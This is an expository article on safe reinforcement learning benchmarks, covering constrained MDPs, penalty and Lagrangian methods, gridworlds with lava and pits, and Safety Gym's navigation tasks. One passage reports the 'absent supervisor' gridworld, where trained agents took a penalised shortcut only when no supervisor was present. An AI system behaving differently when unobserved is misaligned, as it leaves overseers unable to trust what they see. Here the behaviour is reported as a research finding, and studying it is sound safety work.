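# Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning: navigation tasks with unsafe regions, and what their metrics can and cannot show

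## What these benchmarks ask of a learning agent

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with agents that learn by trial and error and must avoid doing harm, both while they learn and afterwards. Researchers compare their methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of simulated tasks with agreed scoring rules. In many of these tasks, a simulated robot or a marker on a grid has to navigate to goals without entering an unsafe region. An unsafe region is any set of states the designer wants the agent to avoid, such as lava cells in a gridworld or marked circles on the floor of an arena. These worlds are much smaller than a street or a factory, but researchers can train agents in them repeatedly and count every unsafe step.

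### A robot, a goal and some hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a benchmark suite from OpenAI. In its Goal task, for example, a small robot moves on a flat floor, using one actuator to turn and another to drive forwards and backwards. The floor has a green goal circle and scattered hazards, which are circles that the robot can drive across but should not.

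The state is the robot's position and speed, together with the locations of the goal and the hazards, at one moment. The robot observes part of the state through simulated sensors. An action is what the robot does next, represented here by a pair of numbers for turning and driving. The policy, which in modern systems is a neural network, assigns probabilities to actions in each state. After each action, the simulator returns a new state and a reward, a number that tracks progress on the task. In the Goal task, the robot receives reward for moving towards the goal and for reaching it, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the simulator samples a new layout of goal and hazards. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode.

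Learning means changing the network's weights to increase the return. The weights start out random, so the robot at first drives about more or less aimlessly. Actions that lead to more reward than expected become more likely, and after some millions of steps the robot usually heads for the goal. Much of this depends on chance, because the starting weights, the layouts and the policy's actions are all drawn at random. A number called the random seed fixes these draws, so the same code with a different seed gives a different training run and sometimes a noticeably better or worse agent.

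The reward does not depend on the hazards, so an agent that maximises return has no reason to go around them. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) plotted the paths of two trained agents over one episode each in *CRAX*, a newer and much faster benchmark with a similar Goal task. The agent that learned from reward alone cut straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. The agent trained with a safety constraint steered around most of the hazards and reached 31. One episode per agent gives only a rough idea of the trade-off, but here an agent could avoid most of the danger while reaching only two fewer goals.

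### Learning about danger by running into it

A robot that does not know which actions are hazardous can find out by trying them. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial arm that learns to assemble a new product in a factory. Some of the movements it tries could damage the arm or the plant, or injure people working nearby. Such harm would make the learning process unacceptable even if the finished policy were perfectly safe. This problem is called safe exploration.

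Unsafe behaviour during training does no harm in a simulator, which is why most reinforcement learning has been able to ignore it. Ray and colleagues expected that to change as researchers moved to problems too complex to simulate well, especially those involving human behaviour, and had to train in the real world. They also pointed out that standard agents that learn without a model of their surroundings or a store of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them, however well they are tuned. The safety of such an agent during training therefore depends on how many unsafe steps it takes, which will rarely be zero.

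### Reward and cost as separate signals

Researchers usually write the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. A CMDP adds a second signal, the cost, and a limit on it. In the navigation benchmarks, the cost c is by default 1 on every step where the agent does something unsafe, such as standing in a hazard, and 0 on every other step.

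For a policy π, let J_r(π) be the expected return and J_c(π) the expected episodic cost, that is, the sum of the costs over an episode, averaged over all the episodes the policy could produce. With a cost limit d, the problem is:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Two features of this line matter later. J_c is an average, so a policy can satisfy the constraint while some of its episodes go far over d. And the constraint has a point of saturation. Once J_c is below d, a further reduction earns the agent nothing, which Ray and colleagues regard as the natural shape of a safety requirement: below some level, less of the unsafe behaviour no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. (Whether a chosen d really is such a level is another matter.)

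Definitions vary a little between papers. Achiam and colleagues use discounted sums, in which a reward or cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ just below 1. At γ = 0.99, an unsafe step 500 steps into the episode counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. Safety Gym uses the plain sum over the episode, so every unsafe step counts the same. The framework also allows stricter constraints, for instance on the probability that the episodic cost exceeds some value, on the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes, or on each state separately. Benchmarks mostly use the plain average over all episodes.

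### Why not just subtract a penalty?

A simpler approach is to subtract the cost, weighted by some λ, from the reward and use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise J_r(π) − λJ_c(π).

λ sets an exchange rate between reward and unsafe steps. Suppose that crossing a particular hazard takes ten steps and that driving around it gives up 0.5 of reward. The agent gains by crossing if λ is below 0.05 and by going around if λ is above it. This break-even point changes when the hazard is in a different place in the next layout. The trained agent's average number of unsafe steps depends on many such trades and on how well the robot has learned to steer, so a designer who wants at most 25 unsafe steps per episode cannot calculate λ from that limit.

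The first of Ray and colleagues' two arguments against the penalty is that designers have no known way to work out the right weight from a safety requirement before training. Too small a weight gives an unsafe agent, and too large a weight may give one that learns nothing. Achiam and colleagues saw both problems when they trained a simulated four-legged "ant" that earned reward for running in a wide circle but was supposed to stay inside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant pursued reward and accumulated very high costs. With a weight of 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward.

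Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did the job more thoroughly. They trained agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks, with ten seeds per weight, and looked for the weight at which the average cost would meet a given limit. That weight differed from task to task and from limit to limit. Even with 250 training runs per task to go on, picking it was hit and miss: on a circle-running task with a limit of 25, agents trained at the chosen weight averaged a cost of 4.75, and on a box-pushing task 28.05. (Spoor and colleagues put some of the deviations down to smoothing in their estimated curves.)

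A suitable weight may still exist. Theoretical work cited by Spoor and colleagues shows that, in an idealised setting, some weight makes the best constrained policy also a best policy for the penalised problem. Finding that weight, according to one account they quote, "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself". Outside the idealised setting, there may be no such weight. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give a toy example in *Position*, a paper on deep learning in general. The task is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin(ε). If a penalty c·sin(x) replaces the constraint, the minimum is at x = π/2 for any c below 1, which violates the constraint, and at x = 0 for any c above 1, which satisfies it by more than required at a large loss in the objective. No value of c gives the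 solution in between. The ant's jump from reckless to useless looks similar, although too few weights were tested to tell whether a good one lay between 1 and 5.

Ray and colleagues also argue that even if the best policy under a penalty weight is safe, nothing holds the agent to the safety requirement during training. This is true, but it also applies to constraints. As Ray and colleagues themselves say of the CMDP framework, writing the limit d into the problem does not control behaviour during training. Only an algorithm that respects the limit at every update would do that, and the most popular constrained algorithms do not. Their first argument is therefore the better reason for preferring constraints.

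Anyone can also check whether an agent meets a limit, and for a benchmark this practical consideration may be decisive. Ramirez and colleagues observe that lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as surely as raising a limit does, yet it can look like routine tuning. They think a penalty may be the better tool for soft preferences, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a cost function can itself be wrong. But stating the limit has a clear advantage where the requirement is firm and the cost function is right.

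### The algorithms

A handful of methods turn up in nearly every comparison.

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) does not use cost. Each update searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those close to the current one, meaning those that assign similar probabilities to actions (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015). Updates stay close because the estimates come from the current policy's experience and become unreliable for policies that differ too much from it.

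Like TRPO, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) ignores cost, but it limits policy changes with less computation. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) defines an objective that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20 per cent. Safety benchmarks use PPO and TRPO as reference points. Their returns show roughly what an agent can achieve when it disregards safety, and their high costs confirm that learning to maximize return does not by itself keep the agent safe.

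PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are the same algorithms with a penalty whose weight moves during training. After each round the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and adjusts:

λ_new = max(0, λ_old + η(J_c − d))

Here η is a step size. With η = 0.01, a limit of 25 and an agent whose cost averages 60, λ rises by 0.35 in one update. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost drops below it. The designer sets the limit d, and the algorithm searches for the weight λ. But the weight lags behind the cost. By the time the cost has come down to the limit, λ has grown large enough to make the agent too cautious; then λ decays, and the cost climbs again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced constraint violations during training to these oscillations. They borrowed a remedy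 from control engineering, letting the weight also respond to the current size of the violation and to how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) offers another controller for the same problem.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from Achiam and colleagues, extends TRPO. Each update searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those near the current policy whose estimated cost is within d. It also calculates the penalty weight from scratch, so no lag builds up. If no nearby policy meets the limit, the algorithm takes a step that only reduces cost.

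CPO has a guaranteed bound on how far one update can overshoot the limit, but the bound is weak in practice. It equals √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1−γ)², where δ is the allowed size of the update and ε measures how much a single action of the new policy can change expected future cost. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1,400 times ε. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is informative only if ε is very small.

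CPO's experimental results are also mixed. In the 2017 paper, it kept cost close to the limit on every task and did so better than a Lagrangian method. Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, who also worked on the 2017 paper, found the reverse on Safety Gym. On a scale where PPO's excess over the limit counts as 1, CPO's excess averaged 0.593 across 18 environments, against 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.018 for TRPO-Lagrangian. They attributed CPO's result to approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder. They also left out a learned predictor of unsafe states that the 2017 paper had used as a safety margin, which may explain part of the gap.

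Tomilin and colleagues tested the plain penalty by running a version of PPO that subtracts cost from reward on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. It stayed within the cost limit on seven tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on seven, eight and eight tasks. This lowered its return, however, and at the two harder levels it never had the highest return among the safe agents.

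### Three questions

A benchmark of this kind can measure whether an agent does its task, whether its final policy is safe, and whether its training was safe. Ray and colleagues measure task performance by average return. To judge the final policy's safety, they compare its average episodic cost with the limit d. For safety during training, they use the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of training steps. They rank any agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that stays within it, whatever its return, and compare the agents within the limit by return and cost rate.

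An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. When PPO-Lagrangian controlled Safety Gym's four-legged robot, it kept excess cost to about 2 per cent of PPO's, but its average return was 0.0 on a scale where PPO earns 1. The robot avoided most of the cost but made almost no progress on its task. With the Lagrangian method that Achiam and colleagues tested on their ant, safety got worse as the agent's skill improved. The ant kept roughly to the cost limit for about 350 rounds of training, but once it learned to run, its cost rose faster than the penalty weight could adjust.

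## Gridworlds with dangerous cells

A gridworld is a board of square cells, some of which are dangerous, such as lava, water or pits. The agent occupies one cell at a time and moves to a neighbouring one. Researchers can calculate how safe a policy is on a board with a few dozen cells and known rules, whereas in Safety Gym they have to run the policy many times and count the safety violations. This is one reason researchers still use gridworlds alongside simulated robots.

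### The rules of the board

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of such boards from DeepMind, and their default rules are typical. A board has at most 10 × 10 cells. On each step the agent moves left, right, up or down, or stays put if a wall blocks it. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal cell, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode stops after 100 steps. The step penalty favours short routes, which may run close to the lava.

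On most of these boards a move always takes the agent in the direction it chose, so a trained agent can walk along the edge of the lava without risk. The lava is a danger only during training. Other designers add a chance of slipping. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, replaced 5 per cent of the agent's actions with random ones. If all four directions are equally likely, an agent walking past a single pit has a 1.25 per cent chance per move of falling in. The 4 × 4 grid in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) has two versions, one with 10 per cent of moves in a random direction and one with 60 per cent.

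A dangerous cell can end the episode or only add to the cost. The 4 × 4 grid has a hazard in the centre that deducts 100 points and ends the episode. In Satija and colleagues' gridworld, the agent can walk through a pit at a cost of 10. This choice affects what an average cost means. If entering a dangerous cell costs 1 and ends the episode, each episode costs either 0 or 1, so the expected cost per episode equals the entry probability, the chance that an episode contains at least one unsafe state. If the agent can continue and each unsafe step costs 1, an average cost of 2 could come from two unsafe steps in every episode or from twenty in one episode out of ten.

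Ending the episode also ends the step penalties, so early in training, an agent that has not yet found the goal can score higher by entering lava than by wandering until time runs out. Suppose the penalty for entering lava is 50 points. The agent loses 100 points if it wanders for the whole episode, but only 51 if it steps straight into a neighbouring lava cell.

### Two routes past the lava

In a small example, an agent can reach the goal in six moves, but moves two to five run beside lava, and each of them carries a 1 per cent chance of slipping in. A detour takes twelve moves and stays clear of the lava. Reaching the goal adds 50 to the agent's return, each move subtracts 1, and entering the lava subtracts 50 and ends the episode.

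The expected return of the short route comes from working backwards. One move before the goal, the agent can expect 50 − 1 = 49. One move earlier it is beside the lava, so the expected return from there is

−1 + 0.99 × 49 + 0.01 × (−50) = 47.01

The same calculation gives 45.04, 43.09 and 41.16 for the three cells before that. The first move is safe and reduces the return by 1, so the value at the start is 40.16. The detour has a return of 50 − 12 = 38. The agent gets past all four risky moves with probability 0.99⁴ = 0.961, so the probability of entering a dangerous cell is 3.9 per cent on the short route and zero on the detour.

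An agent that maximises return therefore takes the short route and falls into the lava about once in 25 episodes. It has learned its task correctly, because under this reward saving six moves outweighs a 3.9 per cent chance of destruction.

A designer who disagrees can raise the lava penalty. With a penalty of L, the short route returns about 42.13 − 0.0394L, which drops below 38 only when L exceeds about 105. A penalty of 100, the figure on the 4 × 4 grid, would still send the agent past the lava. The threshold also moves with the slip probability:

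| Chance of slipping on each risky move | Return, short route | Entry probability, short route | Return, detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40.2 | 3.9% | 38 |
| 2% | 36.4 | 7.8% | 38 |
| 5% | 25.9 | 18.5% | 38 |

The detour becomes the better route once the slip probability exceeds about 1.6 per cent. At 5 per cent it would be better even if lava carried no penalty, because an agent that falls in never reaches the goal. An agent trained on reward alone may therefore look careful on a slippery board and reckless on a less slippery one, even though it gives lava the same weight on both.

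The conflict in this example comes from the step penalty. Frozen Lake, a well-known 4 × 4 board, works differently in the version that *Robust Counterfactuals* adapted from PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities such as that of entering a hole. The agent has to fetch a frisbee and avoid holes in the ice. It receives a reward of 100 for reaching the frisbee and −100 for entering a hole, and either ends the episode. If there is no step penalty or discounting and every episode ends in one of these two ways, the policy with the highest return also has the lowest probability of entering a hole.

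A constraint handles the two routes differently from a penalty. Suppose falling into the lava has a cost of 1 and the expected cost can be at most d. With d = 0.05 the short route is allowed, and with d = 0 only the detour is. With d = 0.01 the best policy chooses at random, taking the short route in about a quarter of episodes and the detour in the rest, for an average return of 38.5 and an entry probability of exactly 1 per cent. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) found that the solutions to their constrained problems were usually random policies too. Following these policies sometimes made the agent wander, so they had it take the safest of the proposed actions instead.

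*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar choice of routes with much larger risks. A car can reach its target by a short route through three hazard cells or by a longer, safe route. The short route has the higher expected reward but crashes in about 27 per cent of drives, the rate expected from three independent risks of 10 per cent.

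The car in their experiment is not given the crash probability, though. It plans from a fixed set of records in which each hazard cell appears only k times. An agent that maximised expected reward took the hazardous route at every k. A second agent, which minimised the average loss over the worst outcomes, also took it when k was small. With no crash on record, it estimated the risk as zero, so its calculation included no crashes to avoid. (A cell with a 10 per cent crash risk has a 35 per cent chance of producing no crash in ten observations.) A third agent considered every crash probability reasonably compatible with the records and planned for the worst of them. It never crashed. This rule works well when the map has a safe detour, but without one it might leave the car with no acceptable route.

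### Exact answers on larger boards

On a full board, a slip may push the agent onto a cell from which it has to find a new way to the goal. The backward calculation still works if every cell gets its own equation. For a fixed policy, let P(s′|s) be the probability of moving from cell s to cell s′. The expected return V and the entry probability F then satisfy

V(s) = Σ P(s′|s) · [r(s, s′) + V(s′)]

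F(s) = Σ P(s′|s) · F(s′)

where the sums run over all cells s′, r is the reward for the move, V is 0 once the episode has ended, and F is 1 in the lava and 0 at the goal. A 10 × 10 board gives at most 100 equations of each kind, which a computer solves at once. The method goes by the name of dynamic programming when the agent also picks the best action in each cell. Nobody has to run any test episodes, so the answer has no sampling error.

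Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, give a compact form for the chance of staying safe over n steps. Take the table of transition probabilities under the policy and delete the rows and columns of the unsafe cells. The rows of the remaining matrix P₀ may now add up to less than 1, and the shortfall in each row is the chance of stepping from that cell into danger. If the row vector μ holds the starting probabilities, then

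Prob(no unsafe state within n steps) = μ · P₀ⁿ · **1**

where **1** is a column of ones. Over long periods this probability shrinks by a nearly constant factor per step, the largest eigenvalue of P₀. An agent that patrolled beside the lava for ever with a 1 per cent risk per move would have a factor of 0.99, and after 69 moves its chance of still being intact would be just under a half.

Lin and colleagues prefer this quantity to expected cost because they think expected cost spreads the danger at one state over the whole trajectory. They argue that a car has to keep its distance at every moment, and that a good average distance does not help if it collides once. Their objection applies to limits above zero. When cost is never negative, an expected cost of zero means that the agent never enters the unsafe region.

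The constrained problem can also be solved exactly when the transition probabilities are known. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of how often the agent takes each action in each cell, so a linear program can solve for these frequencies and find the best policy within the limit. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) compared its agent with this exact solution on 100 random 8 × 8 boards. The agent did not know the transition probabilities, so it estimated them from experience, solved the linear program with its estimates, collected 500 more steps and repeated the process 30 times.

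Estimates based on little experience can make a dangerous policy look safe, so Ma and colleagues raised the predicted cost of actions that the agent had rarely tried. When they adjusted the size of this increase during training, none of the intermediate policies on any of the 100 boards broke the cost limit, and the final return came close to the exact optimum. With fixed increases, the average cost across boards was below the limit of 0.1 from the second round on, but some policies on individual boards still broke the limit. A test without an exact answer for each board could easily have missed these violations.

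Ma and colleagues also prove that a large enough penalty keeps every intermediate policy safe with high probability. But they found that such a penalty was so cautious that the linear program might have no solution, so they used a smaller one in practice. The proof doesn't cover the smaller penalty, but the absence of safety violations on 100 boards is good experimental evidence for it.

### Island navigation and the hidden performance function

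Leike and colleagues' gridworlds score the agent in two ways. The agent receives a reward, but it never sees the performance function, which measures what the designers want. In the absent supervisor world, for example, a shortcut to the goal crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can tell which ones. Stepping on the tile reduces the agent's reward by 30 points only when the supervisor is present, but the performance function deducts 30 points either way. Two standard deep learning agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away, so they earned a high reward but a poor performance score.

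Leike and colleagues call such cases specification problems, because the reward leaves out something the designers care about. Measuring return alone would not have revealed the fault. But the performance function combines task and safety in a single number, so, like a penalty, it sets how much task success can offset unsafe behavior. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, an agent that does nothing, and is therefore safe in these worlds, can score lower than an agent that reaches the goal unsafely. They also wrote each performance function for one world, and finding versions that carry over to other worlds is mostly an open problem.

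In other worlds, the reward and performance functions are identical. One of these, a lava world, tests whether a trained agent copes with a changed layout. Another, island navigation, tests safe exploration. A robot has to cross an island to a goal without touching the water, which would break it and end the episode. At every step, it also receives its distance to the nearest water cell, counted in horizontal and vertical moves. Leike and colleagues want this distance to always stay above zero, including during training.

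The signal gives the robot a real chance of learning without accidents. One move can change the distance by at most 1, so every move is safe from any cell at distance 2 or more. At distance 1, the robot has to work out which side the water is on, but it can always go back the way it came. A robot that used these two facts could explore much of an island before it had to take a risk.

A2C and Rainbow did not use them. Leike and colleagues trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds, leaving out the worst quarter of the runs. Both agents solved the task, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Each of these steps ended the episode and represents a broken robot. A million steps make at least 10,000 episodes, so if the count was only slightly above 100, the robot was lost in at most about 1 per cent of episodes. That many losses may be acceptable in a simulator,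 but with only one physical robot, training would have ended at the first entry.

Neither algorithm could treat the distance as a constraint, so, as Leike and colleagues put it, "it just gets ignored". The result is therefore weak evidence that safe exploration is hard. It does show that two agents with good final policies had been thoroughly unsafe during training, and that the final policy's return does not reveal this. Leike and colleagues had to plot the water entries separately because even their performance function did not count them across training.

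### Craters, pits and wind

Five years before island navigation, Moldovan and Abbeel built a gridworld with no marked dangerous cells. Each cell has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can always go down but can climb only one level at a time, so the danger is getting trapped in a hollow that is otherwise harmless.

They therefore define a policy as safe at level δ if, when the agent is recalled at a random moment, some way of returning would bring it home with probability at least δ, given what it knows about the terrain. In one of their examples, a move is safe at level 0.8 because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen cell would block the way back, so an agent with δ = 1 does not make the move.

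Moldovan and Abbeel also explain why a list of forbidden cells is not enough. They give a small problem in which a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same action in the same state, but differ in what the agent does afterwards and how often. Banning or allowing that action therefore cannot exclude the unsafe policy while permitting the safe one. Most later benchmarks still mark certain cells as unsafe, which makes scoring easy but leaves out dangers of this kind.

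The next experiment simulated a rover on Mars, using height data from orbit for an area of 2 by 1 kilometres divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5. It explored for 15,000 steps, and its score was the reduction in its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy. Without a safety constraint it soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. It scored 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. All three constrained rovers scored higher than the unconstrained one, because a trapped rover adds nothing more to its score, but among the three the score fell as the safety level rose. In the two-route example with a 1 per cent chance of slipping, by contrast, the safe route has the lower return.

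The pits that Satija and colleagues used represent a milder danger. Their board has 12 × 12 cells, of which about 30 per cent are pits. The reward for reaching the goal is 1,000, each step subtracts 1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Each pit entered counts 10 towards a limit of 20, so the agent may cross two pits per episode on average. An agent that crosses exactly two pits in every episode satisfies the constraint, even though its probability of entering a pit is 100 per cent. This constraint makes sense if a pit represents wear on the wheels, but not if it represents a fall. The return is also a poor measure of route choice, since ten extra steps take only 1 per cent off a reward of 1,000.

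Over 20 seeds, Satija and colleagues' method kept to the limit better than an earlier constrained method but earned somewhat less return. It still exceeded the limit early in training because it started from a random policy. They consider this unavoidable for an agent that starts with no knowledge of the danger.

A gridworld in *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) sets the limit at 0. The agent seeks the shortest path to the top right corner of an 8 × 8 board. Eight squares at the top are windy, and on these the wind pushes the agent down one square with probability 0.3, whatever action it chooses. Each entry into an unsafe square counts as 1 toward the limit. Because the limit is 0, the agent must avoid any square from which the wind could blow it into an unsafe one. The short route past the lava, with its 3.9 per cent risk, would exceed this limit.

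Parthasarathy and colleagues used this gridworld to test planning with an inaccurate model. The planner's model left out the wind. A separate safety predictor was trained in a more accurate simulator, though its wind probability was 0.25 instead of 0.3. The agent still committed no violations. The zero limit probably helped, because it forbids any move that risks an unsafe square at either probability. With a limit somewhat above zero, the same error could lead a policy to exceed it.

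### What recent papers use gridworlds for

Leike and colleagues described their gridworlds as minimal safety checks. An algorithm that behaves unsafely on a small grid is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated environment, where testing it is much harder. Passing the check proves far less because, as they point out, tests can reveal a safety problem but cannot rule one out.

Recent work often uses small gridworlds to test methods with mathematical guarantees. *RECREG* (2026) presents a form of shielding, in which a safe backup policy can override risky actions chosen by the policy that is learning the task. In one mode, the method is given the transition probabilities but not the rewards. It calculates in advance which actions keep the risk low enough, so the agent satisfies the safety constraint from the first step of training. In another mode, the method estimates the transition probabilities,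 and its guarantee holds only with high probability and depends on how often the agent has tried each action. Comparing the two modes shows how much of the safety comes from having the transition probabilities in advance.

Lin and colleagues tested their method on a gridworld and on a simulated car with a fixed layout. They split control between a regular controller, which pursues the task, and an emergency controller, which keeps the agent in the safe cells. If some emergency action is safe in every cell whatever the regular controller does, the policy that their algorithm converges to never leaves the safe cells. They state that this guarantee does not cover exploration during training or a policy taken after limited training. Every experiment stops after limited training, so even a method with a proof needs testing.

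In other papers, the agent isn't told which cells are dangerous. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), each cell of a 20 × 20 board has a random reward and a random safety value, and the agent learns both from noisy observations. The new method needed more iterations than one version of an older method but found safe cells faster. The second test uses images of Martian terrain, with safety depending on slope, much as in 2012. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) places craters, quicksand and landmines on its boards. Each hazard is most dangerous at its centre and harmless beyond a certain radius, so the agent can notice rising danger before it reaches a point of no return. The experiments consist of 80 random trials over eight layouts, followed by tests on a physical robot.

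Island navigation is still in use. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) compares hand-written rewards with rewards generated automatically from logical formulas such as "always stay out of the water". The paper scores agents on task completion, a percentage hidden from the agents and modelled on the 2017 performance function. On island navigation, agents trained with the hand-written reward averaged 96.8 per cent, and those trained with the two kinds of generated reward averaged 76.4 and 76.7 per cent. These averages cover all training episodes, so they depend on how quickly an agent learns as well as on how good its final policy is. They do not show how often agents entered the water.

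## Continuous navigation environments with hazards

A robot that moves continuously can clip the edge of an unsafe region, cross it at speed or stop in the middle, whereas an agent on a grid is either on a lava cell or off it. The benchmark's designer has to decide how much cost to assign to each of these behaviours, what the robot can sense, whether it can drive through the hazard, and whether the episode continues afterwards. The same average cost can therefore reflect quite different behaviour in different benchmarks.

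### Five obstacles on a plane

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in about the simplest continuous world that still contains danger. The floor is a 10 × 10 square. Five circular obstacles, with radii between 0.5 and 2, cover about a quarter of it. The agent is a point that starts at (1, 8.5), near the top left, and has 20 steps to reach (9, 1.5), near the bottom right. Its action a is a velocity, and its position s changes by

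s_next = s + 0.05 · a

The reward on each step is minus the squared distance to the goal, so the agent earns more reward by getting close quickly. The straight line from start to goal passes through two of the obstacles, and nothing in the formula stops the agent from moving through them.

Chen and colleagues count an episode as safe only if the agent stays outside all five obstacles at every step, and they estimate the probability of this from 1,000 test episodes. Like Lin and colleagues, they reject a budget of unsafe steps because one collision is too many for a car. An episode counts as equally unsafe whether the agent grazes an obstacle or stays inside it. This definition also slows learning, because in their method an episode with any unsafe step contributes nothing to the estimate of how to make the policy safer. The slowest setting needed two million episodes.

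The safety check uses only the agent's position at the end of each step, so the agent can cut across the edge of an obstacle between two recorded positions without making the episode unsafe. The goal is 10.6 units away, so the agent has to average more than half a unit per step. At that speed it can cut less than 0.1 units into the obstacle, but a faster agent could cut deeper.

The agent observes only its own position. Its policy stores a learned velocity for each of 1,681 points, spaced 0.25 apart, and the agent's average velocity is a blend of the values stored nearby. It can learn to bear left near a certain spot, but it cannot sense the obstacle it is avoiding. If the obstacle were moved after training, the agent would still follow its old path.

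Because the layout is fixed, anyone can check a path by eye, and no agent scores better by getting easier layouts. But a test on this plane can't distinguish an agent that avoids obstacles from one that has memorised a route.

### The parts of Safety Gym

Safety Gym draws a new layout at the start of every episode because Ray and colleagues wanted to rule out memorised routes. They trained their wheeled and sliding robots for ten million steps, or 10,000 layouts at 1,000 steps per episode. They did not set aside layouts for testing, although their software allows it. This matters little for memorisation, because positions vary continuously and a test layout is practically always new to the agent. But test layouts come from the same generator as the training layouts, with the same density of hazards, so a good score means that the agent copes with new layouts similar to those it trained on.

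When the robot reaches a goal during an episode, only the goal moves. If the generator places several hazards close together, the robot faces that cluster for all 1,000 steps. The average cost over episodes combines such layouts with nearly empty ones, so it doesn't show which layouts produced the cost.

The simplest of the three robots, Point, is the one described at the beginning. Car has two separately driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, so it has to coordinate both motors even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each. It has to learn to walk as well as navigate, and it trained for 100 million steps. Ray and colleagues designed its body so that random movements would usually keep it upright and carry it some distance. Low cost is harder to interpret with Doggo than with Point, because a robot that can't walk rarely reaches a hazard.

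Each robot can do the Goal task and two others. In Button, several buttons stand around the arena, and the robot has to touch the highlighted one, after which another lights up. In Push, it has to push a box into the goal circle. Five kinds of object can produce cost:

| Object | What it is | What produces cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the ground that does not obstruct the robot | Being inside it |
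| Vase | A small block that the robot can push | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A rigid, fixed obstacle | Touching it |
| Wrong button | A button that is not highlighted | Pressing it |
| Gremlin | An object that keeps moving | Touching it |

Level 0 of each task has no unsafe objects, so researchers can use it to check that an agent can learn the task at all. Level 1 has some unsafe objects and Level 2 has many. With three robots, three tasks and three levels, the suite has 27 environments, 18 of them with unsafe objects. Each environment's name combines its robot, task and level, as in PointGoal1.

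The levels differ in which collisions have a cost, as well as in density. PointGoal1 has hazards and one vase, but hitting the vase adds no cost. Level 2 has more hazards and more vases, and hitting a vase does add a cost. Push similarly has a pillar at Level 1 that the robot can hit at no cost. The cost at Level 1 therefore doesn't cover everything the robot might damage. An agent that has learned to run into vases at Level 1 must unlearn this at Level 2, and Ray and colleagues suggest using such pairs of levels to study how well agents adapt to new safety requirements.

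### One step in PointGoal1

In Safety Gym, the Point robot's observation is a list of numbers. Some come from standard sensors, such as an accelerometer and a gyroscope, which describe the robot's own motion. Others come from pseudo-lidar, a simplified version of the lidar that real robots use to measure distances with laser light. Pseudo-lidar divides the directions around the robot into bins, with a separate ring of bins for each kind of object. For each hazard, the program records in the matching bin how near it is. If the robot is heading for the goal and a hazard lies just in front of it, the hazard ring and the goal ring both have a reading straight ahead.

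The policy turns this list into two numbers between −1 and 1, perhaps 0.1 for turning and 0.9 for driving. MuJoCo, the physics simulator that Safety Gym uses, then computes the robot's movement. In this example, the robot ends up slightly nearer the goal and just inside the hazard.

Tomilin and colleagues write out the reward for the Goal task in CRAX, which has the same two parts as Safety Gym's:

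r_t = α_dist · (d_{t−1} − d_t) + α_goal · n_t

Here d is the distance to the goal, n is the number of goals reached on this step, and the two α's are fixed weights. If the distance falls from 1.20 to 1.18 units, the first term is 0.02 times its weight.

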